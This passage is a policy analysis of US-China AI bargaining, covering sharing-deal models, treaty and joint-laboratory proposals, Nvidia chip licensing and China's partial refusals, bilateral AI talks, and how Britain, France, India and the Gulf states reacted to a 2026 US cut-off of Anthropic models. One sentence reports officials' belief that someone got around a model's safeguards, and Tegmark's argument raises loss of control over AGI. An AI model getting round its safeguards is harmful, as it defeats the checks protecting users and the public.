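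In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft, Stafford and Trager (2022) use a formal model to work out when a leader would share technology and a laggard would stop racing in return. Two states each have a stock of AI knowledge, and one starts ahead. In every period, each state decides whether to fund research. Research may produce a discovery, which has ordinary economic benefits, but it may also cause an accident that harms both states. At some unknown point, the next discovery by the state in front will be transformative AI, which ends the race. In every later period, the winner benefits and the loser is harmed.

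Under the sharing deal, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one of its older ones, so the gap stays the same. The leader does not share the final discovery. If either state breaks the deal, sharing ends for good and both are free to race. The laggard gets a growing stock of knowledge without paying for research, the leader is certain to reach transformative AI first, and both suffer fewer accidents.

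Paying a rival to stop research may fail where sharing technology with it would work. If the leader pays the laggard to stop, the gap grows until the laggard is too far behind to race, and the leader then has no reason to keep paying. A laggard that foresees this will start racing shortly before that point, so the leader will stop paying even earlier. The same reasoning applies at each earlier date, so the deal can collapse on its first day. This is a version of Fearon's commitment problem. Sharing technology avoids it by keeping the laggard close enough to punish a breach. In the earlier worked example, sharing would stop the junior state's fallback from dropping from 30 to 20.

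The deal often works only when the gap between the two states is the right size. In one of Stafford and Trager's numerical examples, a laggard one discovery behind prefers to race because it has a good chance of winning. At a gap of two, both states prefer the deal. At three or more, the leader keeps its discoveries to itself because it will probably win anyway. When Stafford and Trager reduced the loser's penalty from 4 to 1 per period, no gap led to a deal. The laggard would have conceded the race, but the leader no longer feared losing enough to share anything.

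This result holds only when the value of ordinary discoveries falls in a middle range. If they are worth little, a laggard far enough behind will stay out of the race, sometimes without receiving anything. If they are worth too much, both states race however large the gap. Within the middle range, the model contradicts Anthropic's expectation that a larger lead improves the prospects for cooperation, because a larger lead makes China readier to agree but can also remove Washington's reason to offer terms.

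Judging by the model, the form of the benefits also matters. Amodei did not specify whether a rival would learn how the technology works or only use the finished products. Stafford and Trager say a leader could let the laggard use its AI models over the internet without explaining them, and they group this with payments of money. The leader could cut off such access at any time, and the laggard would meanwhile fall further behind.

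Neither state needs perfect information about the other. The deal can hold even if the laggard can do research in secret, as long as transformative AI is far off or accidents are likely or severe. If the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, the leader can share on a fixed schedule instead. That version may collapse by bad luck, because the laggard cannot tell a leader with nothing new to share from one that is cheating.

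The deal is least convincing at the end, when sharing stops. In the example, the leader has a 40 per cent chance of a discovery in each period, and each discovery has a 10 per cent chance of being transformative. Sharing would therefore last 25 periods on average, after which the laggard would lose 4 in every period for ever. The laggard accepts because the loss is distant and racing would probably not prevent it. Stafford and Trager find that the deal works only if any single discovery is unlikely to be decisive. A government that expects transformative AI by 2028, as Anthropic does, would have only brief benefits to weigh against a permanent loss.

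Stafford and Trager's model leaves out war and sabotage and assumes that the laggard does not care about rank. They cite the NPT as a real example of such a trade. They acknowledge the historian Dane Swango's objection that Washington was not committed to helping the treaty's members and was willing to help some states outside it. They also concede that small states under a nuclear umbrella accept risks in giving up technology that great powers would not accept.

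### Mallaby's non-proliferation treaty

Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist at the Council on Foreign Relations, would make China a joint enforcer. He supported the American chip controls in 2023, but after a book tour in China in 2026 he decided they had failed. Financial Radars' *For AI Safety, It's Time to Align With China* summarises his article in The New York Times as a call to scrap the controls in exchange for a joint strategy to keep advanced AI from terrorists and rogue states. He was more cautious in an interview with The Wire China that May, where he would not give up the controls before a deal but thought loosening or removing them would be "a trade worth considering".

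Under Mallaby's plan, each government would review powerful models before their release, much as the US Food and Drug Administration reviews medicines. Neither would allow open-weight releases, which let anyone download a model and run it. Mallaby thinks every other country would have to accept these rules, because none has an independent supply of AI technology. On the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The AI Trilemma*, he called complete independence "kind of a crazy objective".

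The rules would be equal, but China would have to change more, because its companies have relied more on open-weight releases than the leading American companies have. That burden may be shrinking. One Chinese chief executive told Mallaby that he was unsure how much longer his company could keep its models open, and Anthropic also sees Chinese laboratories keeping their best models to themselves.

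Mallaby would leave the rivalry between the United States and China to mutual deterrence and perhaps to limits on both, as in the Cold War, and give the junior places to everyone else. This arrangement closely resembles the superpower cooperation that Coe and Vaynman describe. Because the plan does not ask China to stay behind, it is easier for Beijing to accept, but it also leaves open whether China would tolerate an American lead.

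His evidence of Chinese interest is thin, as he admits. He spent eight days in China and had about 30 conversations, and his translator warned him that the Communist Party had little interest in anything but accelerating. Two of his friends also object to the plan. Jack Goldsmith, a law professor at Harvard, told him that a treaty can define a nuclear weapon but would struggle to define unacceptable uses of AI. That difference is real but smaller than it sounds, since unacceptable uses of uranium enrichment are also hard to define.

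Chris McGuire, a former White House official, expects the chip controls to hurt China more as AI needs more computing power. Mallaby replies that the controls have left China only about six months behind. If McGuire is right, Washington would give up more than Mallaby thinks but would also have more to trade.

### A joint laboratory and simultaneous access

Neither the United States nor China would have to accept second place if each gave the other every frontier model as soon as it was ready. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, point out that copying a model costs almost nothing, so the leader could let its rival catch up immediately. But they reject a simple promise to share because either government could secretly develop a better model and hand over an inferior one.

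Goldstein and Salib propose merging a leading American laboratory with a leading Chinese one, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. Both governments would put their AI investment into the new laboratory and allow it to recruit the best researchers. As long as the laboratory remained the best in the world, both countries would know they were at the frontier. It would train one base model and adapt it separately for each country. Goldstein and Salib prefer this to disarmament because a state that gave up advanced AI would also lose its medical and economic benefits, whereas giving up missiles frees money for other uses.

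The two countries would also need roughly equal shares of inference compute, the computing power that runs finished models. Otherwise the same model would be worth far more to the country that could run more copies. This would be a large concession by the United States. Anthropic cites an estimate that, under tighter controls, the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. If the same ratio applied to inference, an equal division would require the United States to hand over nearly half its share.

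The laboratory would not remove the problem of secrecy either, because each government could run a hidden programme beside it, using ideas that its own researchers brought home. Goldstein and Salib do not specify where the laboratory would be or who would settle disagreements. China helped to pay for the joint institute at Dubna but refused to share the radio station, and both governments might see a laboratory that could decide their military strength as more like the station.

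### Limits on both countries

Whether a limit on both countries leaves one of them second depends on the kind of limit. A cap on capability lets the country that is behind catch up, while an agreement to slow down by the same proportion keeps the leader ahead. Suppose the American lead equals six months of progress at full speed. If both countries halve their speed, China stays just as far behind in capability but needs a year to reach the current American level.

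A forum post, *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty*, calls on Trump and Xi Jinping to ban the development of unsafe AI everywhere. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that China will reject any deal on "pacing", or slowing frontier development, that makes it permanently second, and that Washington should use the threat of "throttling" to obtain a mutual deal. By September 2026, fear of catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for a meeting between Trump and Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026).

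NIPP (2026), an American defence research institute, warns that Beijing favours AI arms control because China is behind and because it intends to cheat while American law makes US companies comply. China's being behind is a weak objection, since a country that is behind and wants limits might sign them. Cheating is a more serious worry. Stafford and Trager argue that a large secret programme would need staff and equipment that outsiders would probably notice, but they still expect most real agreements to need a way to detect major violations. The Center for American Progress argues that the two governments need a shared self-interest in a deal rather than trust in each other.

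### Tegmark's objection and Amodei's reply

In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark rejects the idea that democracies should try to win, and calls Amodei's 2024 strategy "fundamentally flawed" and contrary to American security interests. He argues mainly that developers are closer to building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at most mental work, than to knowing how to control it. If he is right, an American lead would not protect even the United States, because the first country to build AGI could lose control of it, and its rival would suffer too.

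Amodei's best reply, in his 2026 essay, is that authoritarian countries would carry on even if every company in the democracies stopped developing advanced AI. He could see no way to persuade them to stop without a means of enforcement. He argued that denying them chips would at least give the democracies time to work on safety while staying ahead.

This is a good argument against the democracies stopping alone. It is less convincing against a mutual halt, because Chinese leaders who also feared losing control would have their own reason to stop. The extra time would also be useless if American companies spent it racing one another. Amodei wanted a common legal framework to prevent that, but he admitted that American policymakers had largely rejected even modest measures.

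Amodei has since moved some way towards Tegmark. In the 2026 essay he called substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", but that September he proposed a three-step plan to curb its development (Chen, 2026, *Anthropic's CEO proposes a three-step plan to curb AI development*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that development needed to slow down, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

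### The nearest nuclear cases

No nuclear case matches any of these proposals on every term. The comparisons below rest mainly on what the rival would give up and who would control the result.

| Proposal | What China gives up | What it gets | How long | Who enforces it | Nearest nuclear case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's coalition, 2024 | Competing with democracies | The benefits of AI and no war with a stronger coalition | No end date | The coalition, with nobody to enforce its own promises | Europe's offer of foreign fuel to Iran, 2005: refused |
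| Amodei's chip denial and Anthropic's lead, 2026 | Nothing by consent | Safety talks, but no payment for staying behind | A few years at most, in Amodei's view | American and allied export controls | Suppliers' restrictions on India after 1974: slowed its nuclear industry without winning its signature |
| Stafford and Trager's sharing deal, 2022 | Research towards transformative AI | The leader's older discoveries | Until the leader reaches transformative AI | Each side's threat to end the deal | Civil nuclear technology under the NPT: accepted by most states, but not by India |
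| Mallaby's treaty, 2026 | Open-weight releases and unreviewed models | Looser chip controls and a joint role in making the rules | Not specified | Both governments | Joint American and Soviet sponsorship of the NPT: agreed |
| Goldstein and Salib's joint laboratory, 2025 | A separate national lead, which the United States also gives up | The same base model and about half the inference compute | As long as the laboratory stays ahead | Joint control, with no stated way to settle disputes | The Soviet plan for a jointly run radio station in China, 1958: refused |
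| Mutual limits | Unsafe or faster development, which the United States also gives up | American restraint | Depends on the treaty | Verification and the threat of retaliation | American and Soviet limits on their own arsenals: agreed at rough parity |

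## How China has answered offers of second-rank chips and AI talks

No government has formally offered China a permanent bargain over AI, and the nearest thing to an offer is the chip trade. Since 2022 the United States has decided which AI chips American companies may sell to China, and since 2025 it has twice licensed chips that were useful but not the best. These offers were much smaller than the nuclear ones, because Washington asked for no restraint in return, and Chinese companies that bought the chips could still train the best models they were able to. Beijing let its companies buy some of the chips, but not enough to become dependent on them.

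### The H20 and the "fourth best" chip

In October 2022 the United States banned the sale to China of the best AI chips made by Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market. Nvidia designed slower versions that stayed within the limits. The United States banned those a year later, so Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, and in April 2025 the United States blocked that too. In eighteen months, Chinese companies had twice lost access to chips they had been allowed to buy.

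In July 2025 the Trump administration reversed itself and promised to license the H20. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked the decision to a deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets. He said on television that the United States was offering China only its "fourth best" chip, and wanted to sell enough chips that Chinese developers would get "addicted" to American technology.

On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" in the H20. It cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips, but it published no evidence that the H20 had any, and Nvidia denied that it did. In August the Financial Times reported that some senior Chinese leaders had found Lutnick's remarks insulting, and that regulators had then discouraged companies from buying the chip. Nvidia sold about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October,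 compared with $4.6 billion in the quarter that ended in April, though the American government had also been slow to issue licences.

In September the regulator told companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had made for China. According to the Financial Times, Chinese officials had concluded that domestic processors now matched the ones American rules allowed Nvidia to sell.

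In the same interview, Lutnick insulted China's rank and announced a plan to make China dependent, saying he wanted buyers to become addicted. Even a leader who cared nothing about rank would have reason to refuse a supplier with that plan, so his remarks don't prove that China refused the H20 out of pride, though they are often cited as proof.

### Chips waiting in Hong Kong

Trump made a better offer in December 2025, announcing that Nvidia could sell China the H200 if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. He wrote that Xi Jinping had responded positively. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that the H200 was almost six times as powerful as the H20. By May 2026 Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese firms, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing was restricting purchases.

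Beijing began to relent in July. Feng (2026) reported in *Game-changer?* that Beijing planned to let selected companies buy limited numbers of the chips, and that analysts saw this as a way to ease a shortage of chips for training models while Chinese manufacturers caught up. Companies would have to explain why a Chinese chip would not do. The Information, a technology publication, reported that Beijing might approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total and that officials wanted companies to use Chinese processors first for inference.

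ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries of H200 chips in August. The United States allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

On 5 November Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Two unnamed people gave Reuters that figure, in a report AsiaOne carried as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Another source said that several major internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 chips in the previous few months, about a tenth of the allowance James describes.

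The companies wanted more chips. By the end of October, an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times as much as a year earlier. The chips in Hong Kong would have filled 75,000 of these servers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent therefore gave only part of the explanation when he told CNBC on 20 November that there had been a "paucity of orders" from China (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He linked this to China's efforts to build its own chips, in which he thought it was probably many years behind.

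### The American rule on remote access

Chinese companies could also use American chips without importing them, by renting computing power from data centres abroad. AsiaOne reports that the US Commerce Department moved to restrict this on 16 November. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. Bessent said in his CNBC interview the next day that remote access had been curtailed.

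Foreign data centres had made Beijing's import limits easier to maintain, because companies could train models on American chips abroad while Chinese manufacturers faced less competition at home. If Washington enforces the new rule well, Beijing will have to choose between importing more chips and accepting slower progress. We will learn more from that decision than from anything Beijing has done so far. If it releases the chips in Hong Kong, that will show it tolerates more dependence when refusing them would slow its progress. If it holds them back while its laboratories fall further behind, its objection must be stronger than the record up to November could show.

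### Why Beijing let in so few

Wounded pride may explain the timing of the guidance against the H20, if the Financial Times' sources were right, but it explains much less of what followed. The H200 was far better and Trump offered it without a public insult, yet Beijing still kept most of the chips out. But it let some in, which a government that refused all second-best goods would not have done. Chinese companies also seem willing to buy lower-ranked chips. Reuters reported in October 2026 that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards, a weaker Nvidia product that complies with American export rules, at a combined list price above $35 billion. If Beijing lets them all in, it will be harder to argue that it refuses to depend on American chips.

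Fear of hidden controls could explain why officials prefer Chinese processors for inference. If Washington could switch off a chip remotely, any service running on it would stop at once, while a model already trained on it would survive. But officials with that fear should not have let the first 10,000 chips into each company's data centres. The fear is also a poor reason to make companies keep most of their chips outside the mainland, where foreign governments can reach them more easily. Washington can cause trouble without a secret switch by refusing to sell replacements.

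A desire to protect Chinese chipmakers fits the details best. Beijing allowed imports mainly for training, where Chinese chips were least adequate, and tried to reserve inference for domestic manufacturers. Feng quotes a Shanghai export-control lawyer, Shi Shenchang, who thought Chinese chips were unlikely to close the gap soon. But this motive is hard to separate from security, because the same import limits that help Huawei sell chips also help China prepare for another American ban. Beijing had good reason to expect one, since Washington had already banned two sets of products it had previously allowed.

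Beijing may also have been bargaining. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that it wanted Washington to relax controls on high-bandwidth memory, a component that Chinese firms need to make their own AI chips. Holding back purchases puts pressure on Nvidia, which can lobby in Washington. But three summits in 2026 produced no such exchange. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported that AI chips and export controls were still in dispute after the last summit. If the 2025 report was correct, China wanted the bargaining to give it the means to stop needing American chips.

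Beijing therefore appears to accept inferior American chips as temporary help but to resist relying on them. Mao did something similar in the 1950s, when he took outdated Soviet missiles but refused a jointly owned radio station. The evidence for Mao's motives is much better. Most of what outsiders know about the chip decisions comes from unnamed sources, and the two Chinese agencies that Reuters asked about the chips in Hong Kong did not respond.

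### AI talks from Geneva to Washington

China has been more willing to discuss AI than to rely on American chips. The first official talks took place in Geneva in May 2024. Sun (2026), in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, calls them a cautious but meaningful step. Brookings describes them as a mismatch, because the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. The Chinese delegation also protested American restrictions on China's AI industry, which the Americans had not come to negotiate.

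In November 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed in Lima that a human must control any decision to use a nuclear weapon (China Focus, *The Window Before the Workarounds*, 2026). The American think tank CNAS (2026) says even this took a year of difficult diplomacy. When Trump met Xi in South Korea in October 2025, China raised AI as a general area for cooperation, but the two governments held no further discussions that winter.

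China and the United States agreed to resume AI talks when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the two countries "leading AI powers" that needed to work together. Bessent said the talks should aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. That would make China an enforcer alongside the United States, much as the Soviet Union was under the NPT.

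Xi made a state visit to Washington in September. The two governments agreed to hold an AI dialogue by November and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI. Berkowitz points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that nobody had specified which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

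Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on constructive strategic stability* (2026) records that Trump and Xi also agreed to build a relationship based on "respect, fairness and reciprocity". This wording mattered to Beijing, and Xi used it again in November. It was a small concession for Washington, since it did not oblige Trump to change any export control.

### Equal rights and unequal treaties

Xi had made equality central to China's public position on AI in October 2023, when he announced a Global AI Governance Initiative. The initiative states that all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, have an equal right to develop and use AI, and it opposes exclusive groups and technological monopolies that hold other countries back. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation and warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and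 companies.

China has found partners for this position. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the developing world, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Chinese commentators expected further American curbs but thought these would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. Guancha's interview with the Fudan University scholar Cai Cuihong, *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), presents a decade of American policy as one continuous campaign to restrict Chinese technology.

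An equal right to develop AI is a convenient principle for a country that is behind. It would let China catch up without conceding anything, and China's smaller partners might end up depending on Chinese AI. But even a principle adopted for tactical reasons can become hard to drop. A Chinese government that had told 28 partners that every country may develop AI would find it awkward to give up that right itself.

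Chinese history would make such a treaty even harder to defend at home. From 1842 foreign powers forced China to sign what the Chinese call the "unequal treaties", which opened its ports, limited its tariffs and exempted foreigners from its courts. Chinese schools teach them as the beginning of a century of humiliation. A treaty that let the United States but not China build frontier AI would immediately be compared to them, even if China had signed it freely and received a great deal in return.

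The comparison is much weaker for the chip trade, because China can decline to buy, and it would hardly apply to a treaty that imposed the same limits on both countries. Nor does Beijing reject every unequal treaty. China denounced the NPT for its inequality but joined in 1992 as one of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states, so it may have objected less to the inequality than to being given a low rank.

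### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Nine days before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the two countries would use a dialogue there to share methods of testing AI and set up the direct alert channel (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). After the meeting, he said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations on its own.

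The Chinese account is less specific. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI's security risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, but it does not mention a military agreement. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) reports that the leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety but does not explain what these would be.

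| Commitment or measure | Equal in form? | What is unsettled or unequal |
|---|---|---|
| Human control over the use of nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Yes | Neither side can verify it |
| Dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, September 2026 | Yes | What it will cover beyond general risks |
| Channel for AI incidents, September 2026 | Yes | Which incidents call for a warning |
| Sharing of testing methods, November 2026 | Yes, as Bessent described it | How much each side will reveal |
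| Human involvement in major military decisions, November 2026 | Yes, in Bessent's account | What counts as major; the Chinese account is more general |
| American licences for the H200, since December 2025 | No | Washington chooses the chip and the buyers, and can stop sales |
| Rule on remote access, November 2026 | No | Washington imposed it without China's consent |

Every commitment China accepted in these talks applies to both countries. None limits what either country may develop or changes who is ahead, so neither government had to give up much. When Bessent praised the military understanding in an interview, he also said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead.

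An article in China-US Focus argues that Chinese officials tend to see trust as a condition for cooperation, while Western governments expect cooperation to build it. This is not a strict rule, since China took part in Shenzhen's AI agenda three days after Washington tightened the chip controls. It may have done so because a warning channel requires very little trust. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) still expect the new curbs to test the improvement in relations.

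Even a limit on training frontier models that applied equally to both countries would require far more trust, because each government would have to believe that the other was not secretly training a better model. China has not had to answer such an offer, or an offer of payment to stay behind.

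## How far India, France, Britain and the Gulf states rely on American AI

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals everywhere from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone, including customers in Britain, France and India. None of these countries is a main rival of the United States. Their politicians protested, and some governments asked for exceptions or promised more money for domestic AI, but none stopped buying American AI.

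A country that buys AI from a leader is less dependent than one that accepts permanent junior status, because it can change suppliers and is free to build a competing model. These countries can therefore show what governments will tolerate from a supplier, but not whether they would promise to stay behind the leader.

### Complete AI systems for export

In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of complete American AI systems. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) asked groups of companies to offer packages with five layers: chips and data-centre equipment, data systems, models, security and applications. At least 51 per cent of the hardware's value should normally be American, and Americans should own at least 51 per cent of any company that owns a model in the package.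 No company from a "country of concern", a category that includes China, may take part, even as a subcontractor.

Foreign companies can sometimes supply the main hardware or the models, but only in a package for their own country. France's Mistral, for example, could supply a proprietary model for a package sold in France but not for one sold in India. The rules do not require buyers to stop developing AI. Delivery is not guaranteed, because the US government can endorse a package and still refuse the export licence.

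Companies submitted 78 applications to the AI Exports Program, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* that the Commerce Department chose the first 33 groups in November, and that American diplomats will offer their packages to foreign governments from a "menu". In June, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) had warned in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* against using the programme to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway.

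President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have ranked America's customers by law, giving Britain, France and other close allies almost unlimited access to chips while capping sales to most countries, including India and the Gulf states. The Trump administration dropped the rule before it was enforced. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded it in November, but also imposed licence requirements on advanced chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The bureau also threatened to downgrade countries that tolerate evasion of the new controls on Chinese companies. Washington can therefore still change a customer's standing without that country's consent.

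### The cut-off of June 2026

The government gave Anthropic no written details of its security concern. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says officials apparently believed someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. Officials had a more obvious reason to worry about Mythos, because a model that finds flaws for defenders to repair can also help attackers.

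Britain asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance" (Stan, 2026, *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*). The European Union's cybersecurity agency also lost access, while some early testers, including the American companies Cisco and Dragos, kept access to a preview version of Mythos (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*).

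On 26 June the US government let selected "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that all of them were American. The exemption also covered their foreign employees, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), so a French engineer at one of these companies could use the model while the French government could not. The US government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again.

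European politicians called this a "kill switch". Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that it was probably a security problem in need of better rules and certainly not a deliberate move against allies. That is a fair reading of the first order, which in practice cut off Americans too, but it fits the second stage less well, because the government then chose to readmit only Americans.

The outage did little immediate damage because the models had been on sale for only a few days and Anthropic's older ones kept working. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* correctly predicted that Washington would restore access, partly because the ban also covered foreigners whom American laboratories needed to develop their models. A cut-off after hospitals and banks had relied on a model for years would be a much harder test of what these governments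 will accept.

### Britain

During Trump's state visit in September 2025, Britain and the United States signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, a non-binding agreement to cooperate on AI, nuclear power and quantum computing. American companies announced about £31 billion of investment in Britain, much of it in data centres. The agreement did not restrict British AI. Nick Clegg, a former deputy prime minister and former senior Meta executive, dismissed the investments as "sloppy seconds from Silicon Valley" and said they would not end Britain's dependence on American technology.

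That December, Washington suspended the agreement over trade demands, not security concerns about AI. It wanted Britain to make concessions that included changes to its food standards and its tax on digital companies. A supplier that can use technology in a trade dispute has more leverage than one that would cut supplies only in an emergency.

Britain's AI resources also depend on the United States. Google owns DeepMind, the leading laboratory in London, and Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol, runs on about 5,400 Nvidia chips. Britain's main independent strength is its AI Security Institute, which helped test Fable's safeguards before launch. But the Trump administration later asked American developers not to give the institute new models before release. It reversed that decision in October, according to a Telegraph report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on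 Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

After the June cut-off, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said AI capability was now the central question for national security. Saran (2026), in *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition*, argued that Britain could not rely on allies and had to build more of the technology itself. Britain is in one way worse placed in AI than in nuclear weapons, because after a quarrel with Washington it would still have the American missiles aboard its submarines, but it could lose access within a day to a model running on an American company's computers.

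### France

France has Mistral, the European Union's most credible competitor to the American laboratories, though its models lag behind theirs. In June 2026 Mistral was reportedly negotiating to raise $3.5 billion (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). That is about a tenth or less of the $30 billion to $60 billion that bankers expected Anthropic to raise by going public (DW, 2026, *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns*).

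The French AI and Digital Council, which advises the government, responded to the cut-off with *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It pointed out that hosting American services in French data centres would not stop Washington from switching them off. It wanted France and its neighbours to develop frontier models using part of the capacity of public supercomputers such as Alice Recoque, which the EU is helping to fund. Alice Recoque will use processors from the American company AMD. After a cut-off, France could keep running a machine it owned, but it would struggle to replace the chips.

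President Macron called the American order "strictly nationalist" and asked Trump for access at the G7 summit in Evian, Newsday (2026) reports. He argued that nobody would buy American AI if Washington might shut it off at any moment, and he promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed. The leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give selected countries or companies access to advanced models, according to Stargardter's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. Macron was asking for a more reliable supply, a much smaller demand than de Gaulle's for a share in command.

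The rest of the EU responded similarly. The European Commission wants to triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years. But in late June, with the ban still in force, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that secures supplies of chips and critical minerals. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reports that the EU did not get access to the model until September.

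### India

India joined Pax Silica at the AI summit it hosted in New Delhi in February 2026. It also signed an AI partnership with the United States. In *India and the United States*, a brief for the Institute of South Asian Studies, Raja Mohan (2026) sees the partnership as helping to repair technology ties after a turbulent 2025. He argues that the two countries need each other, because no other partner can offer India as much computing power and the United States wants India's engineers, data and market.

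The Indian government is also paying for national AI through its IndiaAI Mission, approved in 2024, which gives researchers and start-ups cheap access to more than 38,000 chips. In 2025 the mission chose Sarvam AI to build a national language model. Business Today (2026) describes imported processors such as Nvidia's as the foundation of this strategy, and quotes Sunil Gupta, who runs an Indian data-centre company, as saying India will need millions of these processors. Gupta's company would profit from such growth, but even a much smaller programme would rely on imports.

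India raised the cut-off with American officials in Washington in late June, during a Pax Silica meeting. The Deccan Chronicle's *US Assures India AI Access Won't Be Cut Off* reports S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at India's IT ministry, as saying the Americans had assured him that they would not cut off access once granted. Open Magazine's *US, India Working on Structured Framework for Safe Rollout* quotes him as saying only that "for trusted partners, access will not be an issue", which protects India only while Washington considers it a trusted partner. In the 1960s India refused to rely on similarly loose promises of nuclear protection. It accepted the risk this time, perhaps because it was not giving up any technology in return.

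### The Gulf states

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia have accepted more explicit conditions. G42, the UAE's leading AI company, removed Chinese equipment and sold its stakes in Chinese companies before receiving a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft in 2024. In May 2025, Trump and the UAE's president announced a huge data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. The UAE promised to stop American technology from being diverted and to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as its own.

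The United States took another six months to approve chips for G42. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-owned AI company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips, under security and reporting rules.

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) describes a more recent agreement, which permits exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. Qatar's national AI company can have 100,000, and the other 200,000 are for American companies' data centres in Qatar. As under earlier deals in the region, the operators must control physical and remote access and check who their customers are. American officials will monitor the operators.

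These conditions govern who may use the chips but leave the Gulf states free to train their own models. The UAE has its Falcon models, and Saudi Arabia has an Arabic one called ALLaM. The June cut-off still worried the UAE. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister, told Axios that trusted partners should help set such controls "rather than having something that gets imposed". The UAE had accepted strict limits but wanted a say in making them, as Rohan Mukherjee's theory of rising powers would suggest.

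### Do nuclear choices predict AI choices?

| State | What it gets from the United States | What it gave up or accepted | What it builds itself | Does its nuclear choice predict this? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Chips, data centres and models | No formal limits; depends on American permission for access | Public computing and model testing | Yes: it also bought American missiles |
| France | Chips and models | No formal limits | Mistral's models and public computing | Partly: it wants independence but buys more than de Gaulle did |
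| India | Chips and models | Membership of an American-led supply group | National models and subsidised computing | No, at first sight |
| UAE | Chips and American-run data centres | Chinese equipment; security checks; investment in the United States | Falcon models and its own data centres | Yes: it gave up enrichment for nuclear cooperation |
| Saudi Arabia | Chips | Security and reporting rules | ALLaM and its own data centres | No: it resisted giving up enrichment |

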